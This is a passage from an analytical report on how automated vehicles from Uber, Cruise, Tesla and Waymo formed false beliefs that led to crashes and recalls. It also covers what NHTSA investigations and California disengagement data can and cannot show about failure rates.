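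Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when it could only soften a collision. It also removed the suppression. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. Because Uber made several changes at once, the simulation doesn't show which mattered most. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, down from 72, so those tests don't show whether the car could have done without the suppression at the speed of the crash.

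### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) released two reports on the San Francisco crash in a regulatory filing. One was a redacted analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise had hired, and the other was a law firm's report on how the company handled the aftermath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two into a single timeline.

The empty taxi was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her.

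| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What was happening | What the taxi's system believed | What the taxi did |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | She was crossing the taxi's lane | She would be out of the way in time | Accelerated |
| −4.8 | The Nissan was approaching her | Their paths might meet, but it did not consider a collision between them | Kept accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h | Neither would enter the taxi's lane | Continued at 28 km/h |
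| −0.78 | She landed in the taxi's lane | It was tracking her only intermittently | Sped up slightly |
| −0.25 | She was lying just ahead | Something occupied the road | Began to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hit her at 30 km/h | The collision was on its side | Braked to a stop |
| 1.83 | She was under the taxi | It still needed to pull over | Moved off |
| 5.8 | The taxi was dragging her | It had a malfunction | Began its final stop |

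The first belief in the table was correct, since she did leave the taxi's lane in time. The system tracked her for about 36 seconds, then began to lose track of her less than a second after the Nissan hit her. It then planned as if she had never been there, until it detected something blocking the road.

### From a wrong diagnosis to a drag

Cruise's collision software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In San Francisco, an error about position affected that response. The unstable label that did so much harm in Tempe made no difference, because the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a person.

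The software estimated the point of impact from the woman's tracked position just before the collision. By then, the lidar sensors used for this detected little of her except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that should not continue driving.

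The car first stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about 0.05 seconds later. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept its position as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have remained stopped despite the wrong diagnosis.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Her body's resistance made the wheels slip, and the rotation of the left rear wheel no longer matched that of the others. The system took this for a malfunction and stopped the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Exponent found no hardware failure that could have contributed to the crash, so the car apparently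 stopped because of another false belief, about its own condition. Without that false belief, according to Koopman, the drag might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

Koopman also criticises the term "minimal risk condition". The industry standard that defines it requires only a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. In San Francisco, the car had already stopped, then drove on to look for a better place to stop.

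Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had been investigating Cruise cars that became immobilised. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), none of the incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury.

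Waiting would therefore have done little harm. Suppose that blocking the lane for a minute has a penalty of 1 and moving off with a person under the car has a penalty of 1,000. Moving is reasonable only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 0.1%. This car had just hit something that its rules required it to treat as a person.

### How often it could happen again

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and reported that an update would have kept the car stationary. It estimated from past driving data and simulations that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

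Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such a collision happens once every 10 million miles on average, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 39%. If it happens once every 100 million miles, the chance is 5%. The crash therefore fits the higher rate better, though one crash cannot rule out the lower rate.

Even events at the rarer end of the range would matter to a large fleet. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years.

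### Whether the taxi could have avoided her

In a blog post about the findings, Cruise wrote that the hit-and-run driver had launched the woman into the path of its car, which "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

Koopman accepts that the Nissan's driver behaved badly but does not think this fully explains the crash. The taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, which may have broken a California rule that drivers must slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. It then failed to treat a collision a few feet away as a warning. He also points out that Exponent judged the taxi's slow braking against human reaction times, although the industry promotes automated cars partly for their faster reactions.

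Exponent's timings support part of each account. The car could have avoided all contact if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which is when the woman landed in its lane. Koopman argues that an immediate response to her landing would have been enough, but this would have left no time to detect her. However, the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed, and a car that braked in response to that collision would have had time to stop. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the car had responded to the collision. Weaker or later braking could still have reduced the impact speed, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

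There is little disagreement about what followed. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

The evidence for all of this came through Cruise. Exponent relied on the company's data and could not guarantee it was complete. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, but his own timeline depends on them. The NTSB also needed Uber's logs to find out what the software had believed, though it could check the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders.

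Complete recordings are also of limited use if others do not see them. Cruise showed journalists a video that left out the dragging, and its staff did not point it out when they briefed regulators the next day. The law firm found no proof that the staff intended to mislead anyone. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the briefing.

### Waiting at speed and waiting at a standstill

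Uber's system gave a real hazard too little weight because its designers worried about false alarms, while Cruise's system acted at once on a wrong diagnosis. The danger of pausing to check depends on what the car does during the pause. Uber's car approached a person at almost 70 km/h while its software checked the hazard. Uber could have kept the check and had the car brake moderately in the meantime. Cruise's car would have been standing still during a pause.

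Both systems also lost information they already had. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions because it had reclassified her. Cruise's software lost a person it had tracked for more than half a minute, and did not keep even a rough estimate that she was still nearby. A person who has just been hit by a car is hard to track but very unlikely to have left the scene. A system that kept her approximate position, with growing uncertainty, would have had a reason to slow down before the impact and to stay still after it.

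### What two crashes can prove

Two well-documented crashes can show that certain failures are possible and how they unfold. They can also support a claim about causes if changing one factor in a simulation changes the outcome. Cruise's claim about its update comes closest to meeting that standard, but the company ran the test itself.

The two reconstructions cannot establish how common such failures are, or whether a rule does more harm than good overall. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Nobody has published how many needless emergency stops the suppression prevented on those drives, or how many rear-end collisions those stops might have caused. Pulling over after a minor side collision may also usually be the right response. Investigators examined these two cases closely because the outcomes were severe, and the same false beliefs may have occurred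 many times without harming anyone.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five of these ended in a collision, three of them with injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, after the recall and the end of Cruise's operations, so Cruise's estimate of one recurrence every 10 million to 100 million miles will never be tested on the road.

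## What recalls and defect investigations show about deployed fleets

A defect investigation can cover thousands or millions of vehicles, so it can reveal patterns that reconstructing a single crash cannot. In the United States, NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall. Manufacturers can also recall vehicles on their own initiative. If problems continue after the repair, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the repair worked.

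### Phantom braking and poor visibility in Teslas

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) steer, accelerate and brake, but a human driver must supervise them. By February 2022, NHTSA had received 314 complaints about Teslas that slowed suddenly on a clear road while one of these systems or the adaptive cruise control was on. It opened an investigation into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, and closed it on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, or roughly one for every 27 cars, and identified no crashes.

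In a typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, less than half that of an emergency stop. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. Many complaints described sunny conditions and shadows on the road.

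NHTSA concluded that the slowdowns did not shorten the distance to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision. If a Tesla loses 20 mph over three seconds and the driver behind does not react, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 metres. At 110 km/h, a driver following two seconds behind starts with a gap of 61 metres. A driver following at 15 metres would have less than 2 metres left, and the gap would keep shrinking until one of them changed speed.

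Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to address the problem, but publicity also affected the number of reports, because complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. NHTSA said that closing the investigation is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two October 2025 collisions in which a Tesla had stopped on a freeway before another vehicle hit it. The redacted crash reports it cites suggest that driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of each impact. Nobody has established why either car stopped, and one was a 2020 model, which the investigation did not cover.

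The other investigation concerns FSD in glare, dust and similar conditions. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of radar and cameras with cameras alone. It also added software that is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. The relevant belief is therefore about the state of the vehicle's own cameras. If the system wrongly believes they are working normally, it can mistake a failure to detect objects for an empty road.

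NHTSA opened its investigation into Tesla's FSD in low visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. When it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it knew of nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the car hit a pedestrian in the fatal crash. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. NHTSA had learned of additional crashes from Tesla's replies, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

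Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes the crash count may be too low.

NHTSA (2026) opened the engineering analysis to assess whether FSD detects reduced visibility and warns the driver early enough to respond. It covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the website Electrek. The requests cover an internal Tesla document about radar. The investigation also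 extends to a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the investigation.

NHTSA's two files can't establish that phantoms are thousands of times as common as misses, although one covers nearly 26,000 phantom incidents without a crash and the other covers nine crashes involving misses. NHTSA learns of the two errors in different ways. A driver notices when the car brakes on an empty road. But if FSD misses a car ahead and the driver brakes in time, the driver may never learn of the error. NHTSA's count of misses includes only those that ended in a crash.

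Suppose a fleet has phantoms and misses at the same rate, 10,000 of each in a year. If drivers complain about 5% of the phantoms and catch all but ten of the misses, the files will contain 500 phantom incidents without a crash and ten misses that all ended in one.

Drivers also changed the outcomes. They could override phantom braking by pressing the accelerator after the car began to brake, but to make up for a miss, a driver has to notice that the car is not braking, perhaps in the same glare that has impaired its cameras. The two investigations also cover different cars, software and weather, and neither relates its count to the distance driven. The closed investigation suggests that phantom braking rarely causes crashes when a driver can override it, but it provides little evidence about cars without drivers.

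### What failed in Waymo's recalls

Waymo's taxis have no driver on board to correct the system's errors. The company recalled its driving system eight times between February 2024 and November 2026.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck on tow | Prediction of its motion |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Estimate of the harm |
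| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Detection or response |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove past | Prediction of intentions, and priorities |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into flood water | Strength of the response |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Recognition, priorities or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Recognition and response |
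| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Not clear from public accounts |

Neither the number of vehicles in a recall nor the recall itself shows how serious a fault was. The number mostly reflects how fast the fleet grew. NHTSA closed the phantom-braking investigation without a recall after 25,900 reports, whereas Waymo filed its first recall over two low-speed contacts that injured nobody, after discussing them with NHTSA five times. Waymo also writes the filings itself. In the six filings up to July 2026, it left the field for the cause of the defect blank or marked it as not reported, although it explained some of the causes elsewhere on the form.

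In at least four of the eight recalls, the car had detected the thing it went on to hit, pass or enter. The error came later, in what the software predicted or in how much weight it gave to what it had detected, so better detection would not have prevented these failures.

The first case concerned how another vehicle would move. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have mispredicted the pickup's path because the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned, which kept it from following in line behind the tow truck. Software that predicts that vehicles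 will travel in the direction they face, or that a towed vehicle will swing back into line, would make this kind of error, but Waymo did not describe the mechanism.

The car misjudged the harm of hitting the utility pole, which had a low "damage score", but the low score alone was not enough to cause the collision. Waymo listed three other conditions that also had to hold. The pole had to stand within the boundaries of the road, with no hard edge marked on the map between it and the driving surface. It had to be in the car's intended path, as it was when the car pulled over in the alley. There also had to be no other object nearby that the car would have avoided. A motorcycle parked beside the pole might have prevented the collision without correcting the car's error about the pole. Waymo corrected both the software and the map, so a wrong score alone should not cause such a collision.

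The clearest case of a correct belief followed by the wrong action involves a flooded road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that may cause the car to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. An outside observer could have mistaken the incident for a failure to detect the water.

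Easing off suits many doubtful objects, but it does little to reduce the harm of driving into deep water. In the earlier three-action example, easing off was the best choice over a range of probabilities because it reduced the loss from hitting a real object from 1,000 to 300. If it reduced the loss only to 900, that range would disappear, and the car should drive on if the probability of a real object is below about 1% and stop if it is above.

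On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain (the conditions in which they may drive) to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy did not change how the cars respond to water, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes Waymo cars' collisions with gates and chains to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, without establishing which. These faults need different repairs. A chain across a driveway may return too few laser points for the system to register it as an object, or the system may register it but treat it as harmless to touch. NHTSA cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo then told it of nine more, the last on 11 December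 2024. Waymo was still installing the improved software on that date, and the report does not specify which version that car was using. Waymo said the update significantly reduced the likelihood of these collisions.

Four out of eight probably overstates the share of failures in which perception worked, because recalls probably over-represent errors in the later stages. To recall a product, a company needs a fault that it can describe and repair. A rule that ranks two goals in the wrong order is easier to describe and repair than a detector that misses one chain in 10,000. Systems also fail because of perception errors, as in Tesla's poor-visibility crashes.

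### School buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses, then drove past while the signals were still active. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, and Waymo filed a recall in December.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to the combination of two parts of the software, neither of which had caused it before. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove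 on to clear the path.

The first known case came on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. The car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Between 25 September and 14 November, Waymo's cars received 12 traffic citations that the company linked to the fault, though none of those cars hit anyone.

In these cases, the car falsely believed that it was in the way and gave that belief priority over the requirement to remain stopped. Even a true belief would not have justified driving on. Waymo's main repair changed the priority, so a car should now stay stopped even if it makes the same wrong prediction. This is usually more reliable than improving the predictions, because it does not require every prediction to be right.

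Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025 and believed it had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But its cars kept passing stopped school buses, at least one of them for a different reason.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also records five human-driven vehicles that passed the bus while it was stopped.

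Here the false belief came from a person. The robots described earlier that ask for help depend on the person answering correctly, and this car apparently had no safeguard against a wrong answer. Waiting another half minute would have done little harm, while driving on could have put a child at risk, so one "No" from someone hundreds of miles away is weak grounds for moving while the car's own cameras may still show flashing lights. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the preliminary account does not include what the remote assistant could see or the software's level of confidence.

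On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into the repair. Most of the incidents reported during its investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when the repair was supposedly complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

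The repair may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it. The fault had been causing incidents for only about eight weeks before the repair was complete, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. If there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the 36 school weeks that followed, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen by two thirds, even without allowing for a larger fleet. The repair may also have fixed the fault it addressed, and the later incidents may have had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote assistants. NHTSA intends to assess the repair and identify the causes of the later incidents.

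### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. The cars had not recognised the signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Either fault could produce the same manoeuvre. Suppose a slow lorry is ahead and the lane beside it is closed. If the planner assigns a penalty of 100 for getting close to the lorry and 20 for crossing a line of cones, the car will enter the closed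 lane even if it has identified every cone. A car that has not recognised the closure will also enter the lane, because its planner applies no penalty for doing so.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and resumed it on 25 June with new software. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in such a zone. The car can thus act on an uncertain belief, and slowing down does little harm if the belief is wrong. It can also limit the harm when recognition or weighting fails, since the recall concerned cars that drove through these zones at speed.

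The incidents resumed in the autumn, with eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

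Around the same time, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the lanes behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The order applies only in California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban is to remain until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard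 to Public Safety’*).

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no permanent remedy at the end of the month, so the cars stay off freeways. The other concerned cars that had failed to remain stopped at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo had repaired that fault before it filed. The behaviour resembles the school-bus cases, but the public accounts do not establish whether the cars misread the police signals or let another goal override them.

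The update of 6 November also shows how long it takes to find out whether a repair has worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is about 0.22 a day. At that rate, two weeks would pass without an incident about 5% of the time by chance, so Waymo would have needed at least two incident-free weeks of normal freeway driving to be reasonably sure that the update had helped. It would have needed longer in practice, because the incidents came in clusters, which makes quiet periods more common than this calculation assumes. A failed repair can be discovered much sooner, as this one was within three days.

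### The same error in every car

The clusters are what one would expect from cars that run the same software. Several minutes after the first Waymo car hit the pickup in Phoenix, a second Waymo car hit it too. The tow truck had not stopped after the first collision, and the pickup it was towing still stuck out into the next lane. It is more plausible that the software would have mispredicted the pickup's motion almost every time than that both cars made a random error with a chance of one in 1,000.

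Robotaxis running identical software can all make the same mistake at once, unlike human drivers. Suppose 100 people drive past a confusing row of cones each night, and each has a 1% chance of entering the closed lane, independently of the others. On average, one person a night enters it, and the chance that seven or more do so on the same night is about one in 14,000. Now replace the drivers with 100 identical robotaxis whose software misreads 1% of cone layouts, and suppose the layout changes nightly. The average is still one car a night, but on 99 nights out of 100 no car enters the closed lane, and on the remaining night all 100 do.

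Cars with the same software don't always fail together, because they meet the same cones from different positions, in different light and among different traffic. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of cars that passed the closures correctly on the day that seven entered them, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the fleet came to every car making the same mistake. A record of many safe nights is still weaker evidence of safety for these cars than for independent drivers, because the cars share any flaw in their software and may not yet have met the layout that triggers it.

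This becomes more serious as fleets grow. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 and ten times as many by November 2026. If each car drives as much as before, a fleet ten times as large will encounter a rare situation ten times as often, and several cars are more likely to encounter it before anyone understands the first incident.

A shared error can at least be corrected everywhere with a single repair. Cruise updated its collision software across all 950 recalled vehicles, and Waymo installed its school-bus update in every affected car within 12 days. But an error can recur faster than a company can repair the software. Waymo began installing its update for towed vehicles nine days after the two collisions, which had happened minutes apart.

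Restricting where the cars drive is faster, as Waymo showed on the day of the flood. This works when the company knows which places to avoid, such as roads that flood or construction zones on a published schedule. It would have been little help against a badly towed pickup moving through the city.

Updates can also spread new errors. Waymo's August 2025 release changed one prediction method. The change interacted with an existing rule and gave 3,067 cars the same fault: they could drive away from school buses to get out of the way, which Waymo's cars had not done before the release.

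## What disengagement and crash counts can show

Defect files leave out the miles a fleet drove without trouble, so they can't provide a failure rate. Two public records come closer to providing one. California has collected counts of disengagements, which occur when a human or the system switches automated driving off, and the distance each test car drove. The federal government collects crash reports, which researchers can combine with mileage figures from the companies.

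### What California counted

The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report a disengagement when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies reported where the disengagement happened, who or what initiated it, and the cause in plain language.

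The company also decided which takeovers met the definition. Waymo simulates what would have happened without each takeover and leaves it out of the count if nothing bad would have followed, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation. This excludes takeovers by drivers who were only nervous, but the simulation can reproduce the car's false belief. If the simulated scene contains only the objects that the car detected, it will omit a pedestrian the car missed, and the takeover will look unnecessary.

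Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). That was about twice the previous year's distance. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog published figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

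| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog used the figures to argue that Nuro was not ready to carry passengers. But the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collects the reports, warns that it did not design them for comparing companies. With only 20 disengagements, Zoox's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000. The table omits Waymo's commercial rides because companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service. It also omits Tesla, because Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year running (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*).

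This was probably the last full report of its kind, because new rules adopted on 28 April 2026 ended disengagement reporting. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reporting had not given meaningful insight into safety. It also describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The rule's own wording is much narrower, which probably helps explain why companies interpreted it differently.

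Companies testing with a driver now report "system failures" instead, meaning malfunctions or degradations that keep the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A phantom object caused by a reflection in a shop window might not qualify, since every component may have worked as designed. The new reports could therefore include fewer cases of false belief than the old ones.

Another new requirement, to report hard braking, may capture some stops for phantom obstacles. The version that the DMV described in February covers braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a speed loss of at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. That would include an emergency stop for a phantom but not the typical Tesla slowdown in the previous section, at about 3.4 metres per second squared. The count also includes emergency stops for real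 hazards, and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) applies the requirement only to testing, not to commercial service.

### How much analysts put down to perception

Most analyses of what causes disengagements start from the companies' own descriptions. In *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) could classify fewer than 4% of 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018. About 147,000 of the reports came from two companies and varied too little to be useful, and others concerned planned tests or had no clear cause.

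Khan and colleagues found only 238 distinct descriptions in the 2022 reports and 304 in the 2023 reports, because companies reused the same wording. They read each distinct description, assigned it to one of seven categories, and counted how many reports used each description. Apple filed 62% of the reports, so the overall shares mostly describe Apple's cars.

A description of an incident is often not enough to determine its cause. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of a badly planned route, which could result from faulty planning software or inaccurate sensor data. Telling the two causes apart requires the car's logs. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, had such logs for their own research car, which drove 236 km near Munich in September 2025.

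| Analysis | Disengagements classified | Evidence used | Share put down to perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 5,731 | Companies' descriptions, 2014–2018 | 21% |
| Khan and colleagues | 14,617 | Companies' descriptions, 2022–2023 | 17% |
| Seegert and colleagues | 30 | Full logs from one car, 2025 | 40% |

The higher share in the last row may reflect better evidence or weaker perception software. With 30 events, the interval around 40% runs from roughly 25% to 58%, and one expert judged which category each event belonged to.

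Of the 12 perception failures in the logs, eight occurred when the software lost an object it had been tracking and four when it misread a traffic light. None involved a phantom object. In one of the eight, the software lost a bus directly ahead, and the planner began to accelerate toward it. The car passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a takeover, but the other four still amounted to one takeover every 59 km.

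Few classifications of California's reports separate phantom objects from missed ones. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) does, using over 2,500 reports from 2021. As Khan and colleagues summarise it, half of the insufficiencies concerned the system's model of the world, a category that includes wrong maps and wrong predictions of where other road users will go, as well as perception errors.

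### Why the rate misleads

A company can lower its disengagement rate by driving easier miles. If a car needs a takeover once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 20,000 on the highway, it averages 1,905 miles per disengagement when half its miles are in the city. With the same software, it averages 6,897 when a tenth of its miles are in the city.

Cautious test drivers raise the disengagement rate. Companies typically tell them to take over whenever they have any doubt, and Robohub notes that what counts as doubt varies between drivers and companies. Humans initiated about 86% of the disengagements that Khan and colleagues studied. In the Munich tests, six of the 30 takeovers were unnecessary according to the logs. In five of those six, the car was approaching an object it had detected, but the driver apparently could not tell that it had. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*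 notes that the rate may also fall as drivers come to trust a car more, even if the car has not improved.

These effects make a single company's trend hard to read. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have gotten worse, but harder streets or more cautious drivers could have produced the same change.

A more serious problem for studying false beliefs is that an error leads to a disengagement only if the system or the test driver notices it. A system that is confidently wrong detects no problem, so it doesn't hand over control. The driver then has to notice the error, but usually can't see what the car believes, only what it does. If the software mistakes a crouching child for a litter bin and the car passes with plenty of room, nobody takes over and no report is filed, even though the same mistake could kill the child on a narrower street.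 Disengagement counts therefore probably under-represent confident errors relative to errors the system was unsure about.

### Causes within one company

Comparing the causes of one company's disengagements over time avoids some of these problems, because the company's definitions and instructions to drivers may stay the same. Khan and colleagues attributed 45% of Waymo's 163 reports in 2022 to perception, and 25% of its 212 reports in 2023. The number of perception reports fell from about 73 to about 53, and the change in share is too large to be chance if the events were independent.

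Even this comparison needs care, because test drivers wrote their descriptions in response to prompts from the companies, and Khan and colleagues noticed that some prompts had changed between the two years. Earlier figures are even harder to compare. The Robot Report lists 16 of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017 (25%) as a "perception discrepancy". For 2019, *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* relates 61 of 110 (55%) to perception, but that count includes wrong predictions and bad weather. Joining all these figures into one series would show the share of perception problems doubling and then halving, though much of that change may come from the definitions.

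If the categories stay fixed and the routes are similar, engineers can use the recorded causes of disengagements to see which kind of error keeps coming back. Those causes don't show how dangerous the error is.

### The federal crash reports

Companies have less room to choose what counts as a crash than what counts as a takeover. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on at impact or within the 30 seconds before it. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed, such as Tesla's.

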